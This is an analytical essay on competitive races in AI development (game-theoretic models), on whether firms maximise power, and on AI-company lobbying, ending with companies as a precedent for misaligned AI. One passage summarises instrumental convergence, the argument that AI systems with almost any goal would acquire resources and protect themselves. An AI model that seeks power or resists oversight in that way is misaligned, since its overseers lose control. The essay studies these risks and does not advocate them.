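An invented example shows the difference. Two firms are developing the same risky product, and each can be careful or fast. They compete for a prize of 10, which they split evenly if they make the same choice. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. A disaster would cost each firm 20. When both firms are fast, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, so each has an expected payoff of 5 − 4 = 1. The table gives the firms' expected payoffs under two assumptions about the chance of disaster when only one firm is fast.

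| Choices | One fast firm brings a 10% risk | One fast firm brings the full 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each |
| One fast, one careful | 6 for the fast firm, 0 for the careful one | 4 for the fast firm, −2 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

If each fast firm adds 10 per cent to the risk, a firm does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both firms therefore race and end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, like the price war.

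If one racing firm is enough to create the full 20 per cent risk, a firm with a careful rival does better by being careful too, because it earns 5 instead of 4. Racing is the better choice only if the rival races. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and the eight engineers deciding whether to approve an unsafe product faced one too. With these numbers, being careful makes sense only if the firm thinks there is at least a 75 per cent chance that its rival will be careful.

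The two games require different policies. In the assurance game, a credible promise is enough, because neither firm gains by breaking it. Inspections that let each firm see what the other is doing could solve the problem without penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains 1 by breaking the promise, so each must expect to lose more than 1 if it races, either from an imposed penalty or from the rival's later retaliation.

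Making disasters more expensive for the firms, for example through legal liability, also has different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cost above 30 per firm would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. In the assurance game, a higher cost would not restrain a firm that expected its rival to race, because the risk of disaster would be 20 per cent whether the firm raced or took care.

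Both versions leave out losses to everyone outside the firms. If a disaster would cost the public 1,000 and the firms 20, the firms would still choose as the table suggests.

### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the most influential formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0.

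A team may still prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the model represents this with the *enmity* between teams, *e*. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to a team, so at *e* = 1 the team considers it as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easy to work out for two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*.

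1. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff.
3. The follower accepts defeat only if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent.

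Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can increase it too. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Teams know both capabilities |
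|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about their capabilities all choose the same moderate level of safety. Once they know, a leader with a narrow lead must cut safety to stay in front, and narrow leads are common. With complete enmity and no information, the risk rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

These results depend on each team choosing its level of safety once. Nobody can watch a rival, respond to it or stop halfway.

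### Races in which firms can respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Going further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the gains, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly expressed this preference in January 2026.

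If the firms can see each other perfectly and know that both are rational, they stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and follow. If the firms take too long to detect a stop, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who would never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust the initial improvements can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

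Information thus has opposite effects in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how much safety they must give up to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, so it can safely stop too. A policy of openness about AI development could therefore do harm if companies reveal how capable their systems are, and help if they reveal whether they have slowed down. But openness about capabilities can also help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. They found that hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In their model, firms always race when the risk of disaster is low and always hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the same two firms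 could do either, depending on what they expected of each other.

Several evolutionary models, including those in *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), assume instead that a setback hurts only the developers who cut corners. Suppose the leader takes the whole prize, firms that tie share it, and a firm that cuts corners throughout loses everything with probability *p*. Ignoring the smaller costs and earnings in each round, cutting corners against a careful rival is worth an average of (1 − *p*) of the prize, compared with half for being careful. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 1/2. When *p* is above 1/2, it is an assurance game, because a careful firm still gets nothing against a rival that cuts corners. Both games can therefore arise whether or not firms share the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026)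 reports that, in an experiment with a similar race, people's strategies varied more than those of leading language models, which tended towards extremes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies compete, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that best served their joint interests, it would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would reduce the chance only to 53.6 per cent.

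Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies in the model chose to race at that speed. The model estimates what a common rule would change if the scenario were right. It also separates two reasons for racing: each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and each hopes to win the market. The hope of winning accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

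These models show which facts would matter, including how much danger one fast company creates by itself and how soon its rivals would notice if it slowed down. They are not evidence about how real companies behave.

### Firms with room to choose

Selection and price competition put the most pressure on firms that barely break even. Shleifer notes that protests are more likely to stop Nike than a subcontractor with no famous brand from using child labour, because Nike earns enough from its name to afford the extra cost. The richest universities can likewise resist commercial activities for longer than poor ones.

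Spare money lets people act on their preferences, good or bad. Alchian and Reuben Kessel argued that a company earning the most profit its regulator allows loses nothing by turning away good job applicants out of prejudice. Henderson, an economist who wrote a short biography of Alchian, says they used this to explain why regulated utilities discriminated against Jews. Stronger competition would have made this discrimination more expensive.

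In Hart and Zingales's model of clean and dirty technologies, competition can also make it easier for shareholders to reject the dirty one. Suppose a factory can make 100 units, at a cost of 6 each with the dirty technology or 8 each with the clean one, and the dirty technology does 250 of damage to outsiders. At a market price of 10, the dirty factory earns 400 and the clean one 200. Shareholders who vote for the clean technology give up 200, so they must give the damage a weight above 200/250, or 0.8. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the dirty factory earns only 100 and the clean one would lose money. Rejecting the dirty technology now means closing the factory and giving up 100, so a weight above 0.4 is enough.

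At the lower price, however, the clean choice is to shut down. Hart and Zingales accept that managers and workers may care more about keeping the company alive, and that poorer shareholders may care less about ethics. Closing the factory also leaves the market to firms that use the dirty technology, so the example shows that the shareholders had a choice, but not that competition makes an industry cleaner. If the company has one dirty rival, that rival may do more damage with the extra business than the company would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether that would justify staying dirty.

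### Telling constraint from preference

Managers find it convenient to say they had no choice, but sometimes this is false. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fiftyfold and claimed that Delaware law required him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales reply that he could easily have refused to raise the price on the ground that it would ruin the company's reputation, as it did. Nor could he have blamed competition, since a company with close competitors would lose its customers long before its price had risen fiftyfold.

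To judge how much choice a firm had, it helps to start with its finances. If it paid large dividends or bonuses while claiming that it could not afford a precaution, it had room to choose. Losses are harder to interpret, since a firm may be losing money only because it chose to expand quickly.

Investigators can compare the firm with rivals that took the precaution. If those rivals kept their customers and investors, the pressure was weaker than the firm claimed. The comparison has to include rivals that closed, because looking only at survivors would make the precaution seem less risky than it was.

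Changes in competition are better evidence of whether a firm was forced to act as it did. When a rival leaves the market or a new rule binds every competitor, a firm that was acting under pressure should change its behaviour. One that carries on as before probably preferred what it was doing.

A firm's attitude to common rules also helps show whether competition has trapped it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an enforceable rule would raise each firm's payoff from 1 to 5, so a trapped firm should want one. Opposing every such rule counts against a firm's claim to be trapped, although it may reasonably object to a badly designed one. Support for a rule is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because large companies sometimes favour rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

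Internal records can show whether managers ever estimated what holding back would cost, or tried, as far as competition law allowed, to find out whether their rivals would hold back too. They can also show who had the choice. An engineer may have had to meet a deadline or resign, while the directors who set it could have moved it by three months and lost little market share.

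## Whether firms maximise power

Firms with money to spare reveal more about their aims than firms close to bankruptcy, which do whatever keeps them open. If firms maximise power, they will use their spare money to gain it. But firms also expand, buy rivals and lobby governments to make money, so the claim that they maximise power adds to the profit explanation only if it predicts behaviour that the pursuit of profit does not.

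### Four objectives that often coincide

Profit here means the value today of all the money a firm's owners can expect from it. Growth is an increase in the firm's size, measured by sales, staff or assets. Survival means staying in business as a separate company. Power is control over resources and over what others can do. A successful firm often achieves all four at once, and they differ in practice only when more of one means less of another.

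A hypothetical port company has 100 million to spend and four plans to choose from. The figures for the owners include everything the company could earn later, even by overcharging a rival.

| Plan | Gain or loss to owners | Added yearly sales | Chance of lasting 20 years | New control over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernise the cranes | +30 million | 10 million | 80% | None |
| Buy a hotel chain | −10 million | 200 million | 82% | None |
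| Keep the money in reserve | 0 | 0 | 95% | None |
| Buy the only railway to a rival port | −5 million | 20 million | 80% | The rival needs its consent to move freight |

The test for a power maximiser is whether it gives up profit for control. A company that maximises profit modernises the cranes, one that maximises growth buys the hotels, and one that maximises survival keeps the reserve. Only a company whose main aim is control over others buys the railway. If the railway were worth an extra 40 million to the owners, a profit maximiser would buy it too, and the purchase would not show which aim the company had.

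The test is hard to apply because a loss today may be an investment in future profit. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to press reports collected in the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, so its investors evidently expect the losses to pay off, even though they could look like a sacrifice of profit for dominance.

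Giving up income does not by itself show that a company is maximising power, because it may have another reason. Anthropic (2026) says that it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of cyber defenders so that they could fix software vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. This presumably reduced its sales, but the company's stated reason was safety.

Money in the bank is also a form of power. The port company could use its 100 million in reserve for almost anything, while the railway gives it a hold over one rival. There is no agreed unit for adding the two together, so it is unclear what "maximising" power would mean. Giving up profit for control is still useful evidence of power-seeking, because it shows that someone values control beyond the money it earns.

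### From almost any goal to the pursuit of power

The best argument for expecting firms to seek power does not assume that anyone in them loves power. It runs as follows:

1. Every firm has some goal, such as profit, growth or a charitable mission.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less dependence on other people's consent.
3. Firms choose means that serve their goals.
4. Most firms will therefore seek resources and independence, whatever their goals are.
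5. Resources and independence are forms of power, so most firms seek power.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued similarly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals converge on the same means of achieving them.

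Kuipers reaches a similar conclusion about companies by arguing from market selection, which does not require a company to reason about its goals. He adds that companies respond to political threats by using their wealth to influence how people vote. His argument is less convincing for firms that face little competition.

The premise about goals has exceptions. Investors may set up a company to build one bridge and dissolve the company when the bridge is finished. A second restaurant would not help an owner who likes cooking for forty people a night. Companies also have to pay for and manage their resources, and a company that dominates its market may attract the attention of competition authorities.

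The premise about means assumes that firms pursue their goals fairly consistently. Cyert and March's firm, with its conflicting departments, might go years without consistently pursuing power or any other goal. The argument therefore works best for firms that come close to being group agents. It can also apply to the people inside a firm, since an ambitious manager can use a larger budget whatever the firm's goals are.

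Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that firms seek some power, not that they maximise it. Suppose a company spends *K* million on gaining control over its market and this brings in an extra 20√*K* million.

| Spent on control | Extra income | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 100 million | 75 million |
| 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| 400 million | 400 million | 0 |

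A profit maximiser stops spending on control at 100 million, because each further million would bring in less than a million. A power maximiser with 400 million available spends all of it. Both would still be spending at 25 million, so an observer who sees a company buying control at that stage cannot tell which kind it is.

How much control a profit-maximising firm seeks depends on how quickly the returns from more control fall. If each gain in control made the next one cheaper, the firm might have no reason to stop until rivals, the law or a shortage of money prevented it from going further. It would then behave much like a power maximiser, even if nobody in it valued power for its own sake.

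### Managers who want a larger company

Several economists have argued that managers pursue size at the owners' expense. In *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), William Baumol proposed that large firms maximise sales once they earn enough profit to satisfy their shareholders. Suppose a firm earns its highest profit, 20 million, at sales of 100 million. By cutting prices and advertising more it could raise sales to 130 million, but profit would fall to 12 million, the least its shareholders will tolerate. In Baumol's theory, the managers choose sales of 130 million.

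This firm responds to a fixed cost differently from a profit maximiser. If the government charges every firm in the industry 4 million a year, a profit maximiser still sells 100 million, since it owes the same fee whatever it sells. Baumol's managers must cut their sales, because their shareholders would otherwise receive only 8 million.

In *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964), Robin Marris assumed that managers pursue growth rather than sales, and that the threat of takeover limits them rather than a minimum profit. Managers can expand the firm faster than is good for its owners, but if the share price falls too far, an outsider can buy the company cheaply and dismiss the managers.

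Michael Jensen, who had earlier described the firm as a meeting point for contracts, developed the idea in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986). Free cash flow is the money a company has left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Jensen argued that managers should pay this money out to shareholders but have reasons to keep it, because growth puts more resources under their control and tends to raise their pay. He recommended debt as a remedy because managers can cut a dividend when they please, but lenders can sue the company if they aren't paid their interest.

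Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Oil companies became rich when prices rose in the 1970s, and he argued that they then spent too much on exploration and on businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought the owner of the department store chain Montgomery Ward, and Exxon went into office equipment. Jensen cited research by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that between 1975 and 1981 oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration. This suggests that investors expected waste at the time, and that the managers had not just guessed wrongly about future oil prices.

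If Jensen was right, profit-seeking does not explain this spending. The pursuit of power explains it only partly, because owning a chain of department stores gave Mobil little power over anyone outside the company. It did give Mobil's senior managers a larger business to run, and they presumably approved of the purchase.

Research on founders comes closer to testing whether control is chosen over profit. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), the management scholar Noam Wasserman studied 6,130 American start-ups. He measured founders' control by whether they were still chief executive and whether they still controlled the board. Each additional degree of control went with a company value about 17 to 22 per cent lower. Part of this difference may arise because investors insist on replacing the founders of the most promising companies. If founder control causes the rest, many founders accept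 a smaller fortune to stay in charge. That would show what those founders want, but their companies might be more powerful without them.

### Dependence on other organisations

The sociological counterpart to these theories concerns whom a firm depends on. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation has to satisfy whoever supplies the resources it needs. It depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier can decide freely who receives it, and there are few alternatives. For example, a bakery with only one mill in reach has to care much more about what the miller thinks than a bakery that can buy flour from twenty mills.

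Managers of a firm that depends on a supplier can respond by merging with it, forming a joint venture, inviting its executives onto their board or lobbying the government to change the terms. Pfeffer and Salancik showed that American mergers tended to follow the pattern of trade between industries, as one would expect if firms were absorbing the organisations they depended on.

Their theory predicts that firms will try to reduce uncertainty and dependence, which is a more limited aim than maximising power. Most of the responses also limit a firm's freedom somewhat. If the bakery puts the miller on its board, it may get more reliable deliveries, but the miller gets a say in how the bakery is run.

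Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski refined the theory in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005), using data on mergers among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mergers were more common between industries that depended heavily on each other, and less common where one industry depended on the other much more than the reverse. A firm that depends heavily on a supplier has the most to gain from buying it, but a supplier that depends little on the firm has little reason to agree.

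Profit-seeking explains most of these mergers about as well as power-seeking does. If a bakery builds an expensive oven for one kind of flour, the only mill that makes that flour could then raise its price. Owning the mill removes that risk. The economist Oliver Williamson built a theory of the firm on this problem without assuming that anyone wants power. Power-seeking would be the better explanation if firms regularly paid more for suppliers than they could expect to save, but the pattern of mergers alone does not show that they do.

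### When market power buys political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, who with Oliver Hart described amoral drift, considered how a firm's economic and political power can reinforce each other. He pointed out that a large enough firm can change the rules of the market, which standard economic theories treat as given. It can use its profits to gain political influence, use that influence to obtain rules that protect it from competitors, and use the resulting profits to gain more influence. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

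Spending on influence does not always sustain the profits that fund it. Suppose a protected company earns 100 million this year, loses a tenth of its profits each year to new competitors, and spends another tenth on influence. If each million spent adds 1.5 million to its yearly profits, profits rise to 105 million next year. If each million adds only half a million, profits fall to 95 million.

Zingales thought the outcome depended on conditions outside the market, including campaign finance laws, the press, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and the prevailing ideology. His article is mainly an argument with historical examples, and it does not measure how often the circle of money and political power develops. In his account, firms seek political power because it is profitable, so profit-seeking firms have a reason to keep accumulating power for longer than they otherwise would.

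### Buying a rival's drug in order to abandon it

Some of the clearest evidence that firms pay for control over their rivals comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines whether established companies buy start-ups to shut down competing projects. One of its examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

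An invented example shows why this can be profitable. An established company earns 100 million from the only drug of its kind. A start-up could finish a competing drug for 20 million, after which each company would earn 40 million from sales, so the start-up would gain 20 million by going ahead. If the established company owned both drugs, they would earn 110 million in total, so finishing the new one would cost 20 million and add only 10 million in earnings. The established company can therefore buy the start-up for 30 million, abandon the new drug and keep 70 million, instead of the 40 million it would earn with a competitor. The start-up's owners also do better, since they receive 30 million instead of gaining 20 million, but patients are worse off without the second drug.

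Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across 25 years. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. Companies that bought overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue developing them than companies that bought non-overlapping ones. Before the purchases, the two groups of projects had developed at similar rates.

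Other explanations fit the data less well. The result also held for start-ups with only one drug, which counts against the idea that buyers kept a start-up's best project and dropped the rest. Hiring the scientists is also a weak explanation, because only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. As far as the researchers could tell, the start-ups were not already failing. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition authority, and buyers dropped projects from these deals especially often. This suggests that someone planned the deals to avoid scrutiny and that the result was intended.

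Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They do not conclude that society is necessarily worse off, because the prospect of selling to an established company may encourage people to start drug projects.

Profit-seeking explains these findings at least as well as power-seeking does. Buyers were most likely to drop a project when they faced few competitors and their own patent had many years left, which is when a new rival would have cost them the most. The study contains no evidence that buyers paid more than their monopolies were worth. In the invented case, a buyer who paid 80 million would keep only 20 million and would have done better to let the competitor in. Evidence of many such purchases would support the claim that companies value control for its own sake.

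### AI companies on both sides of an election

AI companies have recently begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent 61 per cent more on lobbying the American federal government in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The analysis put their combined spending at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending grew fastest, from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025.

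Fear of regulation is an obvious reason for the increase. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Some of the lobbying directly concerned costs and competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists subjects including export controls, copyright and a bill to make data centre developers pay their electricity costs.

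The sums are small relative to the companies' revenue. OpenAI spent $1.53 million on federal lobbying in the quarter, or about 15 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.11 million out of revenue of $16.96 billion, or about 12 cents per $1,000. Older companies' spending also seems to level off. In the first half of 2026 Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the same period OpenAI almost doubled its spending and Anthropic almost tripled its own. The newcomers seem to be catching up with a normal level of lobbying rather than increasing it without limit. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most among the large technology companies.

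Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, put much larger sums into the congressional elections of November 2026. The table draws mainly on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy it favours | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety |
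| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores, the architect of New York's AI regulation law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores. The networks' win records are a poor measure of their influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Supporting a likely winner may still get a group a hearing, which can be valuable if the group mainly wants to block new laws.

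Not all of this money came from the companies themselves. Brockman donated $25 million as an individual and dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on condition that none of the money went towards electing candidates. That was half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

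Profit-seeking easily explains why investors in AI would pay to prevent regulation. Anthropic's donations are harder to explain. Anthropic says that governments should be able to verify AI companies' safety claims, fine them, and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such rules would reduce its control over its own products. Its leaders may believe in the rules, but they may also expect rivals to find compliance harder, or hope to win customers who value safety. In the same statement, Anthropic supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures to stop others from copying American models, both of which would hold back foreign competitors. If Anthropic campaigned for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, neither profit nor power would be a convincing explanation.

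AI companies also do not share one political interest, since their money went to opposing sides. Part of each network's spending offset the other's, as when two rival firms advertise against each other. Either network might have preferred that both spend less.

The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that companies should give far more than they do if donations buy valuable policies at a good price. They concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics. Such low corporate giving is even harder to reconcile with companies maximising power than with companies maximising profit, since a company that maximised power would keep giving after the returns had fallen below the cost.

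More money does not always bring more influence, however, so even a power maximiser might limit its spending. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, and the defeat of Bores had mobilised supporters of regulation. Meta put $65 million into super PACs and then received $25 million back shortly before the vote (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). It may have concluded that the money would achieve little, which could be a reason to withdraw it whether the firm sought profit or power.

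### Managers who preferred a quiet life

If managers generally want to build empires, they should build faster when nobody can remove them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). In the second half of the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A typical law barred a bidder who bought a large stake in a company from merging with it for several years unless the board agreed.

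The laws applied to companies based on the state where they were legally registered, which was often not where they had their factories. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories owned by companies newly protected from takeover with factories in the same place owned by companies that were not. This made a local boom or recession less likely to distort the comparison.

The protected managers opened fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones and paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. Productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers with more freedom may prefer to avoid hard decisions and quarrels with their staff.

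Profit-seeking does not explain this result, because profits fell. Nor does the pursuit of growth or power, since a manager who wanted either would have used the new security to expand. The finding is especially strong evidence against the claim that firms maximise power because these managers had just gained more freedom to act as they liked.

Todd Gormley and David Matsa found in *Playing It Safe?* (2016) that managers protected by these laws bought other companies in ways that made their own firms safer but cost shareholders money. So some managers did expand their firms, though apparently for security. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) warned that other state laws and court rulings had already changed how exposed many companies were to takeover, so researchers cannot safely attribute every difference to this one type of law. The evidence refutes the idea that all managers build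 empires when they can, but it does not establish how many prefer a quiet life.

### Companies that disappear or hand back their money

Kuipers describes corporations as potentially immortal and notes how powerful compound interest becomes after several decades, but few corporations last long enough to benefit. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within roughly ten years, and old companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones. At that rate, one company in 32 would last 50 years, and about one in a thousand a century.

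These companies did not all fail. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, which usually happened because it had merged or been bought. Profit-seeking explains many of these endings, since shareholders gain when a bidder offers 120 for shares worth 100, but a board that put survival or independence first would refuse such an offer.

The short lifespans of companies are weaker evidence against the pursuit of power than they first appear. A company may try hard to survive and fail. A takeover also ends one company while making another larger, so lifespans could be just as short in an economy where power was steadily concentrating in fewer firms.

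Payments to shareholders are better evidence, because they are voluntary and reduce what a company controls. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024 and spent about $940 billion buying back their own shares. Kuipers argues that an important survival goal for a company is to persuade its shareholders to leave their money in it, but payments this large suggest that large American companies either do not pursue this goal or do poorly at it.

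Some companies go further and divide themselves. General Electric, once the most valuable company in the world, turned its healthcare business into a separate company in 2023 and its energy business into another in 2024. In these spin-offs, shareholders receive stock in the new company, and the old one gives up control of the staff and assets that leave.

Profit-seeking explains these decisions well, because owners benefit when a company returns money it has no good use for, and smaller companies may be easier to manage. The pursuit of growth or power explains them well only as concessions to shareholders who might otherwise sell to a hostile bidder or replace the board. This fits Jensen's account, in which managers would rather keep the money but cannot always do so. Under either explanation, shareholders can make large companies give up resources.

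The absence of payments to investors is weaker evidence than their presence, because a young company may have better uses for the money, as OpenAI's investors evidently believe it has. A company that kept hoarding cash or buying businesses long after its good opportunities had run out would better fit the claim that firms maximise power.

### How much of the power claim survives

Firms often seek control over rivals, suppliers and lawmakers as a means to something else, usually profit. Some managers and founders seek more control than is good for the owners. Neither pattern supports the general claim that firms maximise power. Payments to shareholders and the conduct of protected managers are both evidence against it.

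If a company buys control because it is profitable, regulators can use stricter merger reviews or higher fines to make it stop at a predictable point, when the profit disappears. But someone who values control for its own sake will pay the fine and continue, so regulators may have to take away that person's authority to decide.

The strong claim is most plausible for a company in which one person holds most of the votes, outside shareholders cannot demand their money back, and each gain in market or political power makes the next one easier. Such a company could come close to maximising power, but its controlling owner would endorse the result. Showing that a company accumulated power against the wishes of everyone in it would require evidence that its directors, managers and owners all wanted to stop buying control but kept buying it.

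## What human staff prevent, and what changes when AI does their work

People who warn about advanced AI worry mainly about *misaligned* systems, whose goals differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve. Companies also pursue goals, can do things that no individual can, and sometimes profit at other people's expense. Some writers therefore treat companies as misaligned AIs that already exist, and ask why companies have not done more damage. One possible answer is that they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

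### Companies as a precedent for AI

Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small, and that people had overlooked artificial agents that already exist, such as companies. He feared that companies would subjugate people rather than exterminate them, and compared the human position to that of chickens and dairy cows. He argued that a company is probably not conscious, so it cannot feel the shame and guilt that restrain most people. He hoped that companies could draw on the moral sense of their human members instead. But he also imagined a company, perhaps in finance, so automated that it had no human workers or even shareholders, which would leave it without any human moral sense to draw on.

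In 2018 Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argued that companies fall well short of what AI could become. He accepted that they are more or less agents, and that dividing up the work lets a company such as SpaceX design a better rocket than any single engineer could.

One limit on a company is the quality of its staff's ideas. It can ask many people for a plan and choose the best, but each extra person adds less. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten independent ideas averages about 131, and the best of a thousand about 165, so a hundred times as many people add only 34 points. The managers must also recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a commentator first took for a mistake, and that a committee of Go players would probably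 have rejected.

The other limit is speed. More staff can do more work at once, but they cannot think any faster. Miles thought that governments can control companies in large part because companies react slowly.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that a company's people do not all have the same interests. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would profit the company because she is the one who would go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, much of the benefit would go to people who had taken none of the risk.

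### Why companies have not caused a catastrophe

In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace used companies to test the usual argument that advanced AI will probably be disastrous. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she restated that argument with corporations in place of AI systems. It then runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable.
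2. Their goals differ from human goals, and even small differences become disastrous when a powerful agent pursues them.
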